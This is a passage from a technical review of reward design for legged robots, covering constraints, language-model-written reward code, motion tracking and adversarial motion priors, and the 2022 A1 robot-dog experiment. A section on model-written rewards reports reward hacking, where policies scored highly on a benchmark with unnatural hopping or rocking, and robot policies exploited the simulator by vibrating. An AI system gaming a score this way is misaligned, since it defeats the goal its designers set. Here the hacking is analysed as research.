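Some practices make the weights easier to tune. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) uses only powers of ten as weights and keeps each additional term's contribution one or two orders of magnitude below the task reward. Another practice is to reward improvement in a quantity instead of its level. If Φ(s) scores the posture in state s, a potential-based term gives a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. When these rewards are discounted and summed, the intermediate values cancel, so the policy gains nothing by holding a good posture instead of walking. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their normal values. Ordinary terms with high weights made the policy neglect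 its main task, while potential-based terms worked over a much wider range of weights. Only terms that depend on the state alone are simple to convert, and the penalty on action changes is not one of them.

### Walking with fewer than ten terms

The case for learned style rewards assumes that good walking otherwise needs a complicated reward. Seo and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They note that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, and then train two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk with fewer than ten and without any motion data. Their reward has these parts:

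- tracking of the commanded linear and turning velocities
- a foot-height term that guides the swinging leg
- a penalty for straying from a default pose
- penalties that keep the feet parallel and stop them from crossing
- a reward at every step for not having fallen
- penalties that keep the torso upright
- a penalty on action changes

Several features of the training supplement the reward terms. An episode ends as soon as any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground, which serves the same purpose as a collision penalty. The training data includes mirrored experience, so the policy learns an even gait without a symmetry term. The penalties start small and grow as the robot stays up longer, which makes it less likely to learn to just stand still early in training. The range of each action depends on the joint's limits. The team also randomizes friction, mass, motor gains and the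 delay between command and movement, and pushes the robot every few seconds. Random delay probably discourages rapid shaking such as the robotic fish's flutter.

Engineers still have to choose all of this, so the number of reward terms understates the design work. Seo and colleagues compare learning algorithms, not rewards, and plot only how well the policies track velocity. Their results therefore cannot show which of these aids made up for the missing terms, or whether the short reward makes the robot use more energy or strains its joints more.

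Even so, the short list changes the baseline for judging a style reward. The list has no terms for torque, joint limits or contact force, and only one for smoothness. Most of the other terms concern posture and gait, which a recording contains. Against this baseline, motion data might replace four or five terms instead of 13.

### Limits in place of penalties

A large enough task reward can outweigh a penalty, so the policy may still learn violent movements. A constraint sets a limit in physical units, such as 20 newton-metres, and training searches for the best policy within that limit. This suits hardware limits, which are often absolute. In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026), for example, too much current makes the robot shut down and too fast a landing can fracture it, so a training episode ends when either limit is exceeded.

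*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the smoothness penalties for a G1 humanoid with limits on action change, joint acceleration, torque and joint speed. Once a joint passes 70 percent of a limit, each step carries a chance of ending the episode. That chance rises to 50 percent at the limit for the arms and 25 percent for the legs, and keeps rising beyond it. Training multiplies later rewards by the chance that the episode has survived so far. A policy that reaches an arm limit on two steps in a row therefore earns only a quarter of the later reward it otherwise would, a loss that accurate walking cannot easily make up for.

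On the real robot, the average rate of action change in the upper body was 0.10 radians per second with this method, compared with 0.25 for a policy trained on smoothness penalties. Upper-body joint acceleration was 1.75 radians per second squared, compared with 3.82. Both measures differed little in the legs. In simulation, both policies missed the commanded speed by 0.30 metres per second on average.

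The improvement may come more from setting separate limits for arms and legs than from using constraints. Panchal and colleagues also tested an older constraint method that applied the looser leg limits to the whole body. On the real robot, its upper-body figures were 0.27 and 3.77, about the same as with penalties. Separate penalty weights for the arms might have helped too, but the comparison did not include them.

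Constraints also need tuning. The team chose its limits by measuring how an earlier policy moved. When they lowered the 70 percent threshold to 50 percent, training collapsed. The limits replaced the smoothness terms, but the team kept ordinary reward terms for body height, joint posture, foot clearance and foot sliding. *ECO* (2026), which limits a humanoid's energy use in a similar way, found limits easier to tune than reward weights, but had trouble adding more limits for self-collision and foot contact.

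Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, replaced the reward entirely with constraints, such as a final pose and a maximum leg speed, to train a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up. The algorithm raises the weight of any constraint the policy violates and lowers it once the policy satisfies it. The real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried. Five hand-designed rewards failed at the task in simulation, but the comparison was weak because each had only a pose term and a penalty for falling. The method suits goals that a robot either meets or misses, and Ishihara and colleagues say it may not suit a task such as walking as fast as possible.

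### Reward code written by language models

Engineers can also use a language model to tune the reward terms. In Eureka, a 2024 system, the model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a policy with each, then gives the model data on how each reward's components changed during training and prompts it for a revision.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents for physical systems, describes a test of rewards written by a language model on a real Unitree Go1. With a reward that Eureka had developed purely in simulation, the robot did not walk. A successor system, DrEureka, also prompts the model for safe behaviour and has it choose the ranges for domain randomization. With DrEureka's reward, the robot walked at 1.21 metres per second without randomization and up to 1.83 with it, compared with 1.32 for the human-designed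 reward. A language model can therefore write a reward that transfers better than an engineer's, but the prompt seems to need to specify that the result will run on a real robot.

Automated search also optimizes whatever score it is given. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 walking and crawling policies trained on model-written rewards in a humanoid benchmark. Nine of them scored above 75 percent on the benchmark's own reward, and both human raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, so this is reward hacking, and the benchmark is at least partly at fault. The raters were two of the paper's authors, but they had little doubt on this benchmark, where 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were zero.

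Other projects use the model for a narrower task. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a coding agent found reward terms for a four-legged robot in public code, then copied and tuned them. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) has the model propose formal rules for a gait, and uses expert movements to set the numbers in those rules and reject any rule the movements consistently violate. This method has so far been tested only in simulation.

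*MimicAgent* (2026) reports that model-written rewards are brittle and often do not follow the instructions, particularly for less common robots such as four-legged ones with wheels. It instead has the language model write reference motion, as code that sets the path of the body and each foot. These rough trajectories were good enough to train policies that worked on a real robot. The paper argues that people, too, find it far easier to produce an example of a movement than to design a reward for it.

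## How a style reward is learned from recorded motion

There are two main ways to reward a robot for resembling a recording. A tracking reward compares the robot with a specific frame of a clip at every step. A style reward instead compares short pieces of the robot's movement with the whole dataset, using a network trained to distinguish the two. The style reward came later and addresses a weakness of tracking.

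### Following a clip frame by frame

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to copy motion capture. It notes that hand-designed penalties on effort or impact often improve motion only modestly. Its tracking reward is a weighted sum of four terms, each equal to 1 when the character matches the current frame exactly.

| What the term compares | Weight | Formula |
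|---|---|---|
| Joint orientations (radians) | 0.65 | exp(−2 × sum of squared errors) |
| Joint speeds (radians per second) | 0.1 | exp(−0.1 × sum of squared errors) |
| Positions of hands and feet (metres) | 0.15 | exp(−40 × sum of squared errors) |
| Position of the centre of mass (metres) | 0.1 | exp(−10 × squared error) |

This works well when the policy's only task is to copy the clip. Such policies earned 98.5 percent of the maximum possible return on a walking clip and 95.1 percent on a running clip, but only 48.5 percent on a front flip.

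The reward depends on which frame of the clip is current. A clock called the phase variable runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end, then starts again if the motion is cyclic. The policy receives the phase as an input, and the clock keeps running whatever the robot does.

A robot loses reward for obeying a command to walk at a different speed from the clip, however natural its walk looks. Suppose the clip shows walking at 1.0 metre per second and the command is to walk at 0.8. After one second, a robot that obeys the command is 0.2 metres behind the clip. If both hands and both feet are 0.2 metres from their recorded positions, the third term falls to e^(−6.4), or about 0.002. The centre-of-mass term falls to 0.67, and after another second to 0.20. The joint terms also fall, because shorter steps make the joint angles wrong and slower steps put the legs out of time with the clip.

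Engineers can make tracking less rigid. Peng and colleagues added a task reward to the tracking reward, and when they used several clips, they scored the character against each one and kept the highest score. But each score still depended on matching one clip's timing. Escontrela and colleagues say they avoided tracking for this reason, since their robot dog had to follow speed commands that were not in its 4.5 seconds of motion data.

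Peng (2025), whose software framework *MimicKit* includes both tracking and style rewards, still describes tracking as a good starting point and as highly effective when a robot has to reproduce a motion precisely. He finds style rewards more flexible, but he also finds that training with them is more likely to get stuck in poor solutions, especially on very dynamic motions.

### Matching how often each movement occurs

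Removing the clock requires another way to say that two movements are alike. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare how often the policy and the expert visit each situation. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and P(s₁ = s) is the probability that it is in state s after one step. If a policy is in state A on even steps and state B on odd steps, and γ is 0.9, the bracket comes to 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B. Divided by their total of 10, these become ordinary proportions: 53 percent of discounted time in A and 47 percent in B.

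The occupancy measure is useful because a policy's expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward that depends on states and actions, including penalties no engineer has thought of. If a robot could match an expert's states and actions perfectly, it would also match the expert's torque and smoothness penalties.

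Ho and Ermon arrived at this through inverse reinforcement learning, which first finds a reward under which the expert outperforms every other policy, then trains a policy on that reward. They proved that, with no restrictions on the reward, these two stages produce a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. An algorithm can therefore try to match that measure directly.

An exact match is a bad target in practice because finite demonstrations leave out most states, and a policy that matched them exactly could never enter those states. Ho and Ermon instead minimize the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the policy's distribution of state-action pairs differs from the expert's. They estimate it with a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the expert's pairs from the policy's. The discriminator's output serves as the reward, so the policy improves by becoming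 harder to tell apart from the expert. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a classifier can't tell from real ones.

On a simulated humanoid, the method matched the expert's performance with every amount of data tested. Copying the expert's actions by supervised learning never exceeded 60 percent of that performance. These experts were easy to imitate in one respect, because they were policies trained in the same simulator with the same body, so their actions were recorded and a perfect match was possible.

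A recording of a dog doesn't include the actions that produced the motion, and the dog's body differs from the robot's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) dealt with the missing actions by comparing state transitions, or pairs of consecutive states (s, s′). The difference between bodies is harder to remove. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of such methods, points out that matching transitions assumes the imitator can physically perform them. Motion retargeted to the robot's body is not always physically possible, and when it isn't, no policy can match it perfectly.

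In 2018, Peng and colleagues judged that adversarial imitation of motion capture still compared poorly with standard animation methods. *AMP* (2021) introduced the adversarial motion prior, which largely closed that gap for simulated characters.

### The training loop

AMP trains the policy and the discriminator side by side. With the settings that Escontrela and colleagues used for the robot dog, each round goes like this:

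1. The simulated robots produce a batch of 126,720 transitions. Every new episode starts from a random moment in the dog recordings.
2. The discriminator D assigns a number to each transition. A formula turns that number into a style reward, and the program adds the task reward.
3. The discriminator trains on a mixture of transitions from the dog and from the robots. Its target output is +1 for the dog and −1 for the robots.
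4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the combined reward.

The full training run took about 31,600 such rounds. The original method also keeps transitions from earlier policies and includes them in the third step, which stops the discriminator from overfitting to the latest batch. The discriminator must be retrained for every new policy, which is one reason some recent systems described in *FMP* (2026) replace it with a generative model trained in advance.

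Starting episodes from recorded poses gives the policy information from the data beyond what the reward provides. Peng and colleagues introduced this for motion tracking and used a backflip as their example. A character that always starts on its feet may never discover that being upside down in mid-air can lead to reward, because its early jumps all end in falls. If some episodes start in mid-air, it can practise the landing first. When a style reward appears to teach a gait, part of the success may come from these starting poses.

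The discriminator's loss, which training minimizes, has three parts:

loss = E_ref[(D − 1)²] + E_pol[(D + 1)²] + (w/2) × E_ref[‖∇D‖²]

E_ref is an average over reference transitions and E_pol an average over the policy's transitions. The first two parts are squared errors from the targets of +1 and −1. The third, the gradient penalty, has a weight w of 10. It measures how sharply D changes when its input changes slightly, and it discourages steep slopes around real motion. Without it, the slope can push the policy past the reference motion and out the other side. In tests that removed one component at a time, *AMP* found the gradient penalty important for stable training. (The formula in the robot-dog paper takes the gradient with respect to the network's weights. This seems to be a slip in notation, since the accompanying explanation concerns the slope with respect to the motion.)

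The style reward is

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

A discriminator output of +1 gives a reward of 1, an output of 0 gives 0.75, and an output of −1 or lower gives 0. Keeping the reward between 0 and 1 makes it easier to combine with other reward terms. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) notes that with an unbounded discriminator output, the reward can take any scale, which makes it hard to balance against the terms that stabilize the robot.

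The final step is a weighted sum:

r = 0.35 × r_task + 0.65 × r_style

The original paper used 0.5 for both weights. With weights of 0.35 for the task reward and 0.65 for the style reward, consider the robot from the earlier example, which walks at 0.8 metres per second when the command is 1.0 and earns a task reward of 1.27 out of 1.5. If its style reward is 0.75, its total is 0.44 + 0.49 = 0.93. A robot that matches the command perfectly by vibrating its feet earns the full task reward, but if the discriminator classifies its motion with certainty as not coming from the recordings, its style reward is 0. Its total is then 0.53, lower than that of the less accurate walk.

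Because the style reward is never negative, it also discourages falling, even if the recordings contain no information about falls. A well-matched policy receives a style reward of 0.49 per step, which at a discount factor of 0.99 adds up to as much as 49 over the rest of a long episode. A robot loses all of that if a fall ends the episode, while the fall penalty in the hand-designed reward is 0.5, applied once.

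An always-positive imitation reward can hurt in tasks that end on success. *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (2019) warns that the agent may walk around its goal without ever reaching it, because reaching it ends the episode and the agent stops collecting reward. In the paper's experiments, training with such a reward usually failed, and the remedy was to subtract a constant or the batch average from the reward.

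### What an ideal discriminator would reward

The formulas make it possible to work out what the style reward measures. Let p(x) be how often a transition x occurs in the reference data, and q(x) how often it occurs under the policy. Ignoring the gradient penalty, x contributes

p × (D − 1)² + q × (D + 1)²

to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p(D − 1) + q(D + 1) = 0, so the best possible output is

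D = (p − q) / (p + q)

It follows that 1 − D = 2q/(p + q). Putting this into the reward formula gives

r_style = 1 − (q / (p + q))²

| How often x occurs | D | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the reference (the limit as q goes to 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Three times as often in the reference | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Equally often in both | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three times as often under the policy | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| Only under the policy | −1 | 0 |

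A policy that matches the data perfectly therefore earns a style reward of 0.75 at every step, rather than 1. All its movements then earn the same style reward, so only the task reward can differ between them.

The reward also depends on how often the policy produces each motion. Suppose half of the reference data is trotting and half cantering, while the policy trots 80 percent of the time. Trotting then earns 1 − (0.8/1.3)² = 0.62 and cantering earns 1 − (0.2/0.7)² = 0.92. Trotting earns less because it is more frequent in the policy's motion than in the reference data, not because the trot itself is flawed. If the policy switched entirely to cantering, cantering would earn only 0.56 once the discriminator adapted.

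A style reward therefore also influences how often the robot uses each gait, which the engineer may not want. If the user asks only for a slow trot, the style reward is still higher for cantering. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) reduces this conflict by giving the discriminator the commanded speed as an extra input, so that it can score walking higher at low commanded speeds and running higher at high ones. The paper also uses a separate discriminator for getting up after a fall.

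The last row of the table matters most, because an ideal discriminator gives zero reward to every movement that never occurs in the data, whether it is a trot with slightly longer steps or wild thrashing. A 4.5-second recording at 30 frames per second has only about 135 frames, while the robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so the robot will almost never reproduce a recorded transition exactly. A discriminator that had perfectly memorized the recording would therefore almost always give the robot zero reward.

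The method works because real discriminators fall short of this ideal. A neural network trained on one trot tends to give similar trots partial reward, and the gradient penalty encourages this by keeping the output from changing too steeply. How different a motion can be and still earn some reward depends on the network, its inputs and the length of training, as well as on the dog's recorded motion. If the discriminator becomes too accurate too early, its output saturates and the reward stops guiding the policy.

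### Which divergence the method minimizes

Both *AMP* and Escontrela and colleagues say that the least-squares loss minimizes the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the reference and the policy. They rely on a proof in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2016) that establishes a narrower result.

In their notation, the discriminator's target is b for real data and a for generated data, and the generator tries to bring the discriminator's output to c. They show that the generator minimizes the chi-squared divergence between p + q and 2q, which works out as

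∫ (p − q)² / (p + q) dx

but only if b − c = 1 and b − a = 2. *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), a later version of the work, keeps both conditions. AMP has a = −1 and b = 1, so the second condition holds, and the first requires c = 0. But AMP's style reward is highest when D is 1. That makes c equal to 1 and b − c equal to 0, so the theorem does not cover AMP.

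Even where the theorem applies, the divergence is not the plain chi-squared between p and q, which divides by only one of the two densities and can grow without limit where that density is close to zero. *LS-IQ* (2023), which analyses a related imitation method, shows that comparing the expert with a mixture of expert and policy keeps the divergence bounded. It links unbounded divergences to unbounded rewards and unstable learning.

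AMP still aims at the right place. With an ideal discriminator, the policy's average style reward is

1 − ∫ q³ / (p + q)² dx

The integrand equals q × f(p/q), where f(t) = 1/(1 + t)². Because f is convex and decreasing, the integral is at least f(1) = 1/4 by Jensen's inequality. The average style reward therefore cannot exceed 0.75, and it reaches 0.75 only when q = p. In the two-gait example, the policy that trots 80 percent of the time averages 0.68.

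Mao and colleagues found that image generators trained with c = 0 and with c = b performed similarly, and they used c = b for the rest of their work. The gap in the theory therefore probably matters little in practice. But because of that gap, a guarantee about chi-squared divergence is no reason to trust a style reward, and any such guarantee would also assume an ideal discriminator.

### The first results, on simulated characters

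The 2021 paper was about computer animation, so none of its characters had to work on hardware. They included a humanoid, a dog and a Tyrannosaurus. The humanoid learned to follow a commanded direction and speed, dribble a ball, walk up to a target and punch it, and run, leap and roll through an obstacle course.

For the punching task, the data included walking and punching clips, with no labels for when to use each. Tracking methods usually need a planner or annotations to make that choice. The task reward favoured reaching and hitting the target, the style reward favoured movements like those in the clips, and the policy learned on its own when to switch from walking to punching.

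The choice of clips also limited what the characters could do. In the speed-following task, a policy trained only on walking clips could not keep up with fast commands, and one trained only on running clips could not slow down enough. When copying a single clip, *AMP* usually matched the motion slightly less accurately than tracking did, even after the comparison corrected for differences in timing.

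These results showed that a style reward could produce convincing motion without a clock or a planner. They had no bearing on simulator exploitation, because in animation, graceful motion is a success even if the character produces it by exploiting the simulator.

### What goes into the discriminator

The discriminator receives a short list of numbers calculated from the motion. For the robot dog, Escontrela and colleagues used joint angles, joint speeds, the linear and angular velocity of the trunk, and the positions of the feet at two moments one policy step apart, which is 33 milliseconds at 30 steps a second. Li and colleagues report that other systems use up to eight frames, which would cover about a quarter of a second at the same rate.

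The list leaves out motor torques, target angles, contact forces and floor friction, none of which a recording of a dog contains. Some newer methods, such as *ADP* (2026), get force-related data from computed reference motion instead.

The occupancy argument implies that a policy that perfectly matches the distribution of a list of features also matches the average of any quantity that can be calculated from them. The trunk's bounce and roll are in the robot dog's list, so a perfect match would make a penalty on either one redundant. Two policies can match the dog equally well and still differ widely in torque and impact force, which are missing from the list, as with the rapidly switching target angles described earlier.

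The discriminator's inputs only partly cover some features of the motion. The trunk's tilt is in the recording, but not among the inputs that Escontrela and colleagues list. A steadily tilted trunk has no angular velocity, so the discriminator could detect it only indirectly, for example from legs bent by different amounts. The duration of each step is also only partly covered. A 33-millisecond window can show that a foot is in the air, and matching the data will reproduce the share of time that feet spend there, but the window does not directly show whether the foot made one long swing or several short ones.

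Whether imitation works can depend on which features the discriminator receives. When *AMP* removed the velocity inputs, training failed for some motions, and a character that should have learned to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. This happened even though a discriminator that receives two consecutive poses can, in principle, work out the speeds from the difference.

Adding inputs to the discriminator can also backfire. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) applied adversarial imitation to a robotic table game in which a peg strikes a ball, and gave its discriminator single state-action pairs. The discriminator was right only 55 to 60 percent of the time, and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 that pure guessing would give. In theory, this means the policy has nearly matched the expert, but the policy played badly. The paper suggests that the discriminator may have been telling the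 two apart only by the size of their actions. A discriminator can fail to distinguish the policy from the reference because the two are alike, or because it relies on features that miss the difference.

### Features and weights that engineers still choose

Li and colleagues list several misconceptions about adversarial imitation, two of which concern style rewards' reputation for removing manual design.

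Learning a style reward from recorded motion still requires feature design, because engineers choose the discriminator's inputs. Li and colleagues compare this to choosing the terms of a reward. The discriminator can't detect important differences if it has too few features, and it quickly overfits and saturates if it has too many. *RoboStriker* (2026), which trains humanoids to box, uses joint rotations, joint velocities and the angular velocity of the trunk. *SkillX* (2026), which trains them to play football, uses 136 numbers per frame over several frames, chosen separately from the policy's own inputs.

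If the style reward's inputs include the trunk's forward speed, as they did in the robot-dog experiment, obeying an unusual speed command can lower the reward. RoboStriker leaves that speed out, which gives the policy more freedom to move at speeds that are not in the data. An engineer who adds or removes this input therefore changes how strictly the robot is held to the recorded speeds, much as they would by adjusting a reward term.

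Li and colleagues argue that the scale of each input acts as a hidden weight, because a discriminator responds more readily to inputs with large values. It is therefore also a misconception that the method has no hand-tuned weights for different features. The gradient penalty shows how large the effect can be. If the discriminator's output D falls by 1 when a knee bends 0.1 radians too far, the slope is 10 per radian, and with a penalty weight of 10 the penalty is (10/2) × 10² = 500. If the same angle is expressed in degrees, the 0.1 radians become 5.7 degrees, the slope is 0.17 per degree, and the penalty is 0.15. The motion is the same, but the penalty for reacting to the knee is now about 3,000 times smaller.

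Engineers usually deal with this by normalizing the inputs. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a large comparison of design choices, describes the standard procedure, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, or by 0.001 if the standard deviation is smaller. The mean and standard deviation can come from the demonstrations or from the policy's experience during training.

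Normalization replaces one set of feature weights with another. If the statistics come from the demonstrations, features that barely vary in the data get the most weight. A dog filmed on flat ground might roll its trunk with a standard deviation of 0.02 radians. A robot that leans 0.2 radians into a turn would then be ten standard deviations from the mean, while an equally large error in a knee that swings widely would have little effect. With a few seconds of data, these weights depend on a handful of strides. If the statistics come from the policy's experience, the weights change as its behaviour changes during training.

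Papers also differ on the loss function. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes AMP with a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, and targets of 1 and 0, instead of a least-squares loss with targets of +1 and −1. The values worked out above, such as 0.75 for a perfect match, hold only for the least-squares version.

An engineer who uses a style reward therefore no longer sets separate weights for torque, bounce or foot timing, but must choose the clips, the features and their scaling, the window length, the gradient penalty and the balance between style and task. Many of these choices can carry over between projects, but their effect on the reward is harder to inspect. With a reward made of 13 written terms, the engineer can read how much the robot loses for each radian of tilt. With a discriminator, the engineer has to vary the tilt and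 measure how the output changes. *KlaskTron-IL* ran this test on the distance between peg and ball, and found that its discriminator ranked the distances in the same order as a hand-written term in the expert's reward. The policy trained on that discriminator still played badly, but *KlaskTron-IL* suggests that engineers could use such a test to decide which terms to write by hand.

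## The 2022 robot-dog experiment

Escontrela and colleagues trained the simulated A1 with three different rewards: the task reward alone, the task reward plus the 13 hand-designed terms, and the task reward plus the style reward learned from the dog recordings.

During training, the robot received random commands to walk forwards at up to 2 metres per second or backwards at up to 1 metre per second, step sideways at up to 0.3 metres per second, and turn at up to 90 degrees per second. Random shoves changed the trunk's velocity by up to 1.3 metres per second. Training took 16 hours on one GPU. Escontrela and colleagues released their code and the dog data, so another group could repeat the training.

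### Speed tracking

This table gives the average speed of each policy in simulation, with the error in brackets. All figures are in metres per second.

| Commanded speed | Style reward | Hand-designed terms | Task reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 (−0.04) | 0.41 (+0.01) | 0.42 (+0.02) |
| 0.8 | 0.77 (−0.03) | 0.88 (+0.08) | 0.82 (+0.02) |
| 1.2 | 1.11 (−0.09) | 1.28 (+0.08) | 1.22 (+0.02) |
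| 1.6 | 1.52 (−0.08) | 1.67 (+0.07) | 1.61 (+0.01) |
| Average size of error | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The robot matched its target speed about as closely with the style reward as with the hand-designed terms. It was always a little slow with the style reward and a little fast with the hand-designed terms. These speeds are averages over time, so they don't show changes in speed within a stride. A robot that swings between 0.6 and 1.0 metres per second can still average 0.8.

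The policy trained with the task reward alone tracked speed best and vibrated its feet. Putting the average speeds into the task reward's formula gives a speed term of about 0.98 for this policy and 0.94 for the other two, out of a possible 1. Nothing else in the task reward penalised vibrating, so even this small difference favoured it.

### The vibrating policy

Escontrela and colleagues attribute the vibration to inaccurate simulated dynamics. That is plausible, but they did not test it, since they ran this policy only in simulation. If the real motors could deliver the large torques and high speeds that the vibration needs, the policy might be reward hacking rather than exploiting the simulator. An engineer could investigate this without risking a robot by adding the real motors' measured limits and delays to the simulator and rerunning the policy.

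The vibration also appeared in a different simulator, RaiSim. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained the A1 there with a reward for walking at the target speed, a bonus for staying upright and a penalty on energy use. When they removed the energy penalty, every policy tapped its feet at high frequency, and in one case the robot fell off the terrain after four seconds. They warn that such movements can burn out the motors and do not transfer to hardware. Still, the two simulators may share an error, so the RaiSim result doesn't show which part of the physics is wrong, if any.

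Domain randomization probably did not prevent the vibration either. Escontrela and colleagues describe it as part of their general training set-up, which suggests they used it for all three rewards. If so, the policy learned a vibration that worked across a wide range of friction, body mass and motor gains.

Fu and colleagues removed the tapping with an energy penalty, but that is not always enough. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained a newer Unitree robot, the Go2, with a penalty on mechanical power and limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, action changes and body tilt. Without the limits, the policy exploited simulator inaccuracies despite the power penalty. Its worst joint broke a limit on 53 percent of control steps, compared with 0.5 percent with the limits.

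### Cost of transport

Cost of transport is power divided by weight times speed. Escontrela and colleagues counted a motor's power only when it was driving a joint, not when it was braking one. They measured these values in simulation:

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Style reward | Hand-designed terms | Task reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
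| 1.6 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

(The text of the paper puts the top of the hand-designed range at 1.65, but the highest value in its table is 1.54.)

The robot used 21 to 32 percent less energy when trained with the style reward than with the hand-designed terms, and the saving was smallest at the highest speed. For a 12-kilogram robot, about the mass of the A1, the values at 0.8 metres per second correspond to 84 watts with the style reward, 142 watts with the hand-designed terms and 772 watts with the task reward alone.

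The vibrating policy uses more power as the robot speeds up, from about 690 watts at the lowest speed to 980 at the highest. Its cost of transport still falls, but that need not mean the robot moves more efficiently. Most of the power apparently goes into shaking, which the robot does at any speed, and a faster robot covers more distance while it shakes.

The paper gives a spread for each value but does not specify whether it comes from several training runs or from repeated tests of one policy. Two training runs with the same reward can produce different gaits, so if each column describes a single policy, part of the difference between the style reward and the hand-designed terms could be due to chance, even though the differences are larger than the spreads.

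Energy savings in simulation can also shrink on a real robot. Kordos and colleagues compared policies with and without their power penalty. In simulation, the penalty reduced the cost of transport from 1.18 to 0.28, about a factor of four. On the real robot on flat ground, it fell from 1.49 to 0.73, about a factor of two. The hardware figures are rough estimates, and the simulated ones average over several speeds, so the factors are only loosely comparable. The policy trained with the penalty still had the lower cost of transport on the real robot, which is mildly encouraging for the 2022 result.

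Absolute energy figures are hard to compare between papers because the definitions differ. Suppose a motor does 10 joules of work to swing a leg forward and then absorbs 4 joules to brake it. Escontrela and colleagues would count 10 joules, Kordos and colleagues 14, and Fu and colleagues 6. None of these measures includes the heat a motor produces when it holds a joint still under load, so all three would be zero for a robot standing still with bent legs, even though it drains its battery.

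### Gait changes

With the style reward, a single policy used several gaits. At 0.8 metres per second the robot paced, swinging both legs on one side together. At 1.7 metres per second it trotted, moving diagonal pairs of legs together. When the commanded speed jumped from 1 to 2 metres per second, it switched from a pace to a canter, in which all four feet briefly left the ground in each stride. The cost of transport stayed fairly steady during the pace. During the canter it spiked at each push-off and dropped while the robot was in the air.

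Escontrela and colleagues say that pacing is the best gait at low speed and that cantering saves energy at high speed, as gait changes do for horses. They did not check this by making the robot pace at 2 metres per second. Bellegarda and Ijspeert compared gaits more systematically in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026). They trained one policy to perform 11 prescribed gaits and measured each in simulation. On the easiest terrain, the gaits that used the least energy were generally walks, the pace and the amble. The trot used the least energy in only about a quarter of the combinations of speed and terrain they tested. Pacing at low speed is therefore a reasonable choice, at least for the robot they simulated.

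The gait changes are good evidence for using motion data, because energy penalties have had trouble producing them in a single policy. Fu and colleagues got a walk, a trot and a bouncing gait by training a separate policy for each of three target speeds. When they trained one policy on all speeds, it learned only the walk and the trot, and it trotted at high speeds where trotting wastes energy. They solved this by having the single policy first imitate the three separate ones. Kordos and colleagues' policy trots at every speed. The dog recordings already contained several gaits, and the robot learned in one training run when to use them.

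### Hardware trials

The style-reward policy worked on the real A1 without further training. The robot followed smoothly changing commands for forward speed and turning rate, including speeds absent from the dog recordings, and walked a route with sharp turns. Escontrela and colleagues show it on their project page cantering at up to 2 metres per second, running a figure of eight, and following joystick commands through a course with tight turns. Another video shows an "informal race" against the controller from Fu and colleagues.

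These trials show that the method can produce a policy that works on a real robot. They give little evidence of how reliably it does so, because the paper doesn't report the number of attempts, the number of falls or the success rate. It also doesn't compare energy use on hardware between the style reward and the hand-designed terms, so the saving of 21 to 32 percent has been shown only in simulation.

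Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge on the project page that policies trained with hand-designed rewards also transfer to hardware, and the trials do not show that a style reward transfers better. They claim instead that a style reward takes much less work, but they did not measure the work. They do not report how many settings they tried before choosing the weights of 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task, or how long anyone spent tuning the hand-designed terms for the A1.

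### Gaps in the comparison

Escontrela and colleagues used domain randomization with every reward they tested, so their experiment cannot show whether the style-reward policy would have worked on the robot without it. Li and colleagues argue that transfer depends mainly on measures such as randomization and accurate modelling of the robot, not on the choice of imitation method.

The starting poses taken from the dog recordings may also confound the comparison, because the paper does not make clear whether the other two policies used them. A run with the task reward and these starting poses, but no style reward, would have helped to separate the effect of the poses from that of the style reward.

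The experiment also used only one robot, one set of recordings and one hand-designed reward. Rudin and colleagues had to adjust their own reward for the light A1, and a badly adjusted reward would make any alternative look efficient. The 13 terms penalize torque and joint acceleration but not mechanical power, which the cost of transport measures.

### Where the energy saving came from

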